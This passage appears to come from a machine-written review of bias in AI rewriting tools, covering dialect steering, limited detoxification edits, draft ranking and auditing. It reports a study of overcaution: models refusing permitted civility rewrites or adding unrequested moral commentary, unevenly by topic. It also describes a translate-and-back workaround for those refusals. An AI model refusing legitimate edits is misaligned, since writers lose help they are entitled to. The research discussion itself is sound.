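Steering raised the share by 18 to 24 percentage points, roughly three times the gain from giving examples. The improvement was smaller when measured by the models' own probabilities. Steering reduced the overall preference for SAE by 7% to 21%, and giving examples worked nearly as well in Phi-3 and DeepSeek. AAE endings remained much less predictable than SAE endings for every model.

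Three native speakers of African American English (AAE) on the research team compared continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which came from a steered model. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the ordinary version in 9.8%. They flagged 5.1% of the steered versions as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of the ordinary ones. This is encouraging because, in earlier research, asking ChatGPT to match a writer's dialect had made stereotyping worse.

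The side effects were mostly small. After SAE openings, the models still chose SAE endings about as often as before, and scores on general knowledge and arithmetic changed by no more than 2.5 points. Phi-3 declined the most, with its perplexity on SAE rising by 19.4%. Too much steering did more damage. At the highest strength, Phi-4 chose SAE endings after SAE openings 68% of the time on the validation texts, down from 89%.

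A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't change its hidden states, so this remedy is mainly for developers and users of open models. The models were continuing texts, not editing them, so it is unknown whether a steered model would keep a writer's "ain't nobody" when editing or add dialect features the writer never used.

*Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) and *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) apply steering to political bias. The 2025 study scored the results by counting politically loaded keywords, which is a weak measure of stance because people on both sides of a dispute use many of the same words. The 2026 study built its steering directions from statements in the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, and used them to push models towards neutrality in several languages. Neutrality may suit a chatbot answering questions about politics, but a polishing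 tool should preserve the writer's own position, and a push towards neutrality would weaken opinions on every side.

### Limiting what an edit may change

Another approach is to restrict what the model can change. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared two ways of using Qwen2.5-7B to make 60 offensive texts civil. In one, the model could rewrite only the harmful phrases, which were marked in the text. In the other, it could rewrite the whole sentence. Thirty-one people then compared each pair of results without knowing which method produced which.

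Free rewriting won the most votes on 39 texts and limited editing on 15, with no clear winner on six. The gap came from the texts Park had classed as mild, where free rewriting won 26 to 1. On the texts classed as strong, limited editing won 14 to 13. Park's classes were improvised and nobody validated them, so they aren't a sound basis for choosing a tool's method.

People who preferred the limited edit mostly said that it avoided unnecessary changes or kept the meaning. Those who preferred the free rewrite mostly said that the limited edit left too much harm. Hostility can come from a whole claim rather than a phrase that can be removed. For instance, the invented sentence "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" is hostile but contains no insult to cut.

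These raters were readers, not the original writers, who might have cared more about keeping their point. The phrases were also marked in advance, mostly by people, whereas a deployed tool would need a classifier to mark them. If the classifier misclassified AAE as abuse, the tool would edit only the words it should leave unchanged. Better toxicity labels would help, but retraining on corrected labels has so far only reduced this error. Park didn't compare writers by politics or dialect.

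Automatic scores can't show which method is better, because the result depends on how much weight each goal gets. On 30 of the texts, limited editing won 86.7% of comparisons when only similarity to the original counted, and 23.3% when only toxicity reduction counted.

Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, avoids part of this problem by setting minimum standards before ranking the drafts. One model writes three versions: a minimal edit, a change of tone and a fuller paraphrase. The same model then scores each version from 0 to 1 for toxicity (*T*), preserved meaning (*S*) and fluency (*F*), without knowing which instruction produced it. The software rejects any version with *S* below 0.72 or *F* below 0.70, and ranks the rest by

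0.55(1 − *T*) + 0.30*S* + 0.15*F*

Suppose one draft changes the subject and scores *T* = 0.02, *S* = 0.40 and *F* = 0.95, while a faithful draft scores 0.30, 0.85 and 0.90. The formula alone would rank the unfaithful draft higher, at 0.80 to 0.78, but the minimum standard for meaning excludes it before the ranking starts.

On 100 texts, choosing among the three versions raised Wang's overall quality score from 0.539, for the best single instruction, to 0.589. Most of the benefit came from having varied drafts, since further rounds of revision added only 0.006. A later version of the method, which makes at most one repair and only if toxic words remain, scored 0.660 on a new set of texts. Run on its own, it would need about 12 model calls per text, far more than a single rewrite needs.

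The quality score combines a list of banned words, the overlap with a human rewrite and a simple check of fluency. A rewrite that changed "for" to "against" would barely lower this score. The meaning check should catch this, because its instructions cover negation, certainty and intent, but it relies on a small language model. Kaliutau found that language models often approve a changed claim when the surrounding prose has changed too. Wang used no human judges and didn't compare groups, so we don't know whether the minimum standards protect everyone's views equally well.

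### When the model refuses to edit

A tool can also treat groups differently by refusing some requests. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to make hateful or offensive texts civil while keeping their meaning. The models refused or added moral commentary in 2.7% to 32.5% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

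The researchers divided each topic's share of these refusals by its share of all the texts, so a ratio above 1 means that the topic was overrepresented among the refusals. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. The models also refused texts more often when they were more toxic, so harsher attacks on certain groups could explain some of the differences. The ratios concern the groups that the texts mention, not the groups that the writers belong to.

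Im and colleagues reduced the refusal rate from 11.78% to 1.09% by translating the English texts into Chinese, having the model rewrite them, and translating the results back. This workaround is a poor one for dialect speakers, because a message in AAE would probably come back in standard English. Translation might also remove the regional phrases that a preservation prompt is meant to keep.

### Closing a gap by one measure and widening it by another

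Even a remedy that targets differences between groups can fail if it uses the wrong measure. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) studied climate change messages that language models had written for different audiences. The messages in each pair shared a stance and theme but addressed different groups, such as men and women. The messages for men sounded more certain on average, and those for women used warmer words.

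One measure, the Persuasion Bias Index, scores each message's wording for agency, certainty and commands. A simple program that replaced words affecting the index cut the average absolute difference in scores between messages for men and women from 0.727 to 0.309.

The remedy worked by that measure, but two language models that had not taken part in the editing rated the pairs as more different afterwards. They scored differences in assertiveness, certainty, forcefulness and warmth from 0 to 3, and the average rose by 0.053 with one model and 0.063 with the other. The same thing happened with messages for different age groups, and when a language model made the edits. This may be because the index doesn't measure warmth, so an edit could match two messages for certainty while making one colder.

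The increases are small, and neither judge's ratings are definitive. A person's ratings of 160 pairs agreed only weakly to modestly with those of the language models. Still, a developer who checked only the index would have reported a success.

Islam also compared different choices about which message to edit. Always changing the one with the lower index score produced inconsistent results. A more flexible method allowed at most one edit per pair, to either message, with a separate language model choosing the edit. It reduced the rated differences more, but mostly because it edited more pairs. Automatic checks flagged possible changes in meaning in 24.1% of all gender pairs, compared with 15.5% when the method had to edit both messages or neither. One accepted edit changed the message's intended age group and part of its advice.

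These messages were written for groups rather than by them, but the developer of a rewriting tool must also choose which group's treatment to change. Suppose a tool softens 30 of every 100 conservative posts and 15 of every 100 equally blunt progressive ones. The developer could close the gap by softening 15 more progressive posts or 15 fewer conservative ones. Either change would make the rates equal, but softening fewer conservative posts would leave more people's words intact.

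For polishing, that is the better choice, because nobody asked the tool to soften anything. In civility rewriting, the better choice depends on which group's edits were wrong. If a tool leaves attacks on women unchanged but softens similar attacks on other groups, it should edit more of the attacks on women. Measuring the gap can't show which direction is right, so developers should say which one they chose and why.

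### What an auditor should require

An auditor should test the old and new versions of a tool on the same drafts, including matched pairs from both political sides, and report each side's results separately. If polishing makes everyone seem 8 points more extreme, and a remedy lowers this to 7 points for conservatives and 1 for progressives, the average falls by half to 4, but the tool now affects the two sides unequally.

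The drafts should also come in several dialects, such as AAE, Indian English and Nigerian English, with an SAE version of each for comparison. A remedy designed for one variety may not work for another, and a remedy for political bias could also remove dialect. Speakers of each variety should judge the results, because an edit can keep a dialect marker but lose the tone of the sentence.

Auditors should test a remedy with a different measure from the one used to select the edits. A tool that picks drafts with a stance classifier will almost always score better on that classifier. A better test is to have readers judge the edits without knowing which version they are seeing. Auditors should also record how often writers accept the new edits, since a fairer tool won't help if people switch it off.

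Finally, the auditor should count refusals as results instead of discarding them. If a tool used to reverse 10 of every 100 anti-abortion posts and now refuses to edit those 10, its reversal rate among completed edits falls from 10% to zero. The tool no longer misrepresents those writers, but it doesn't help them either, and if it edits every pro-choice post, it still treats the two sides unequally.
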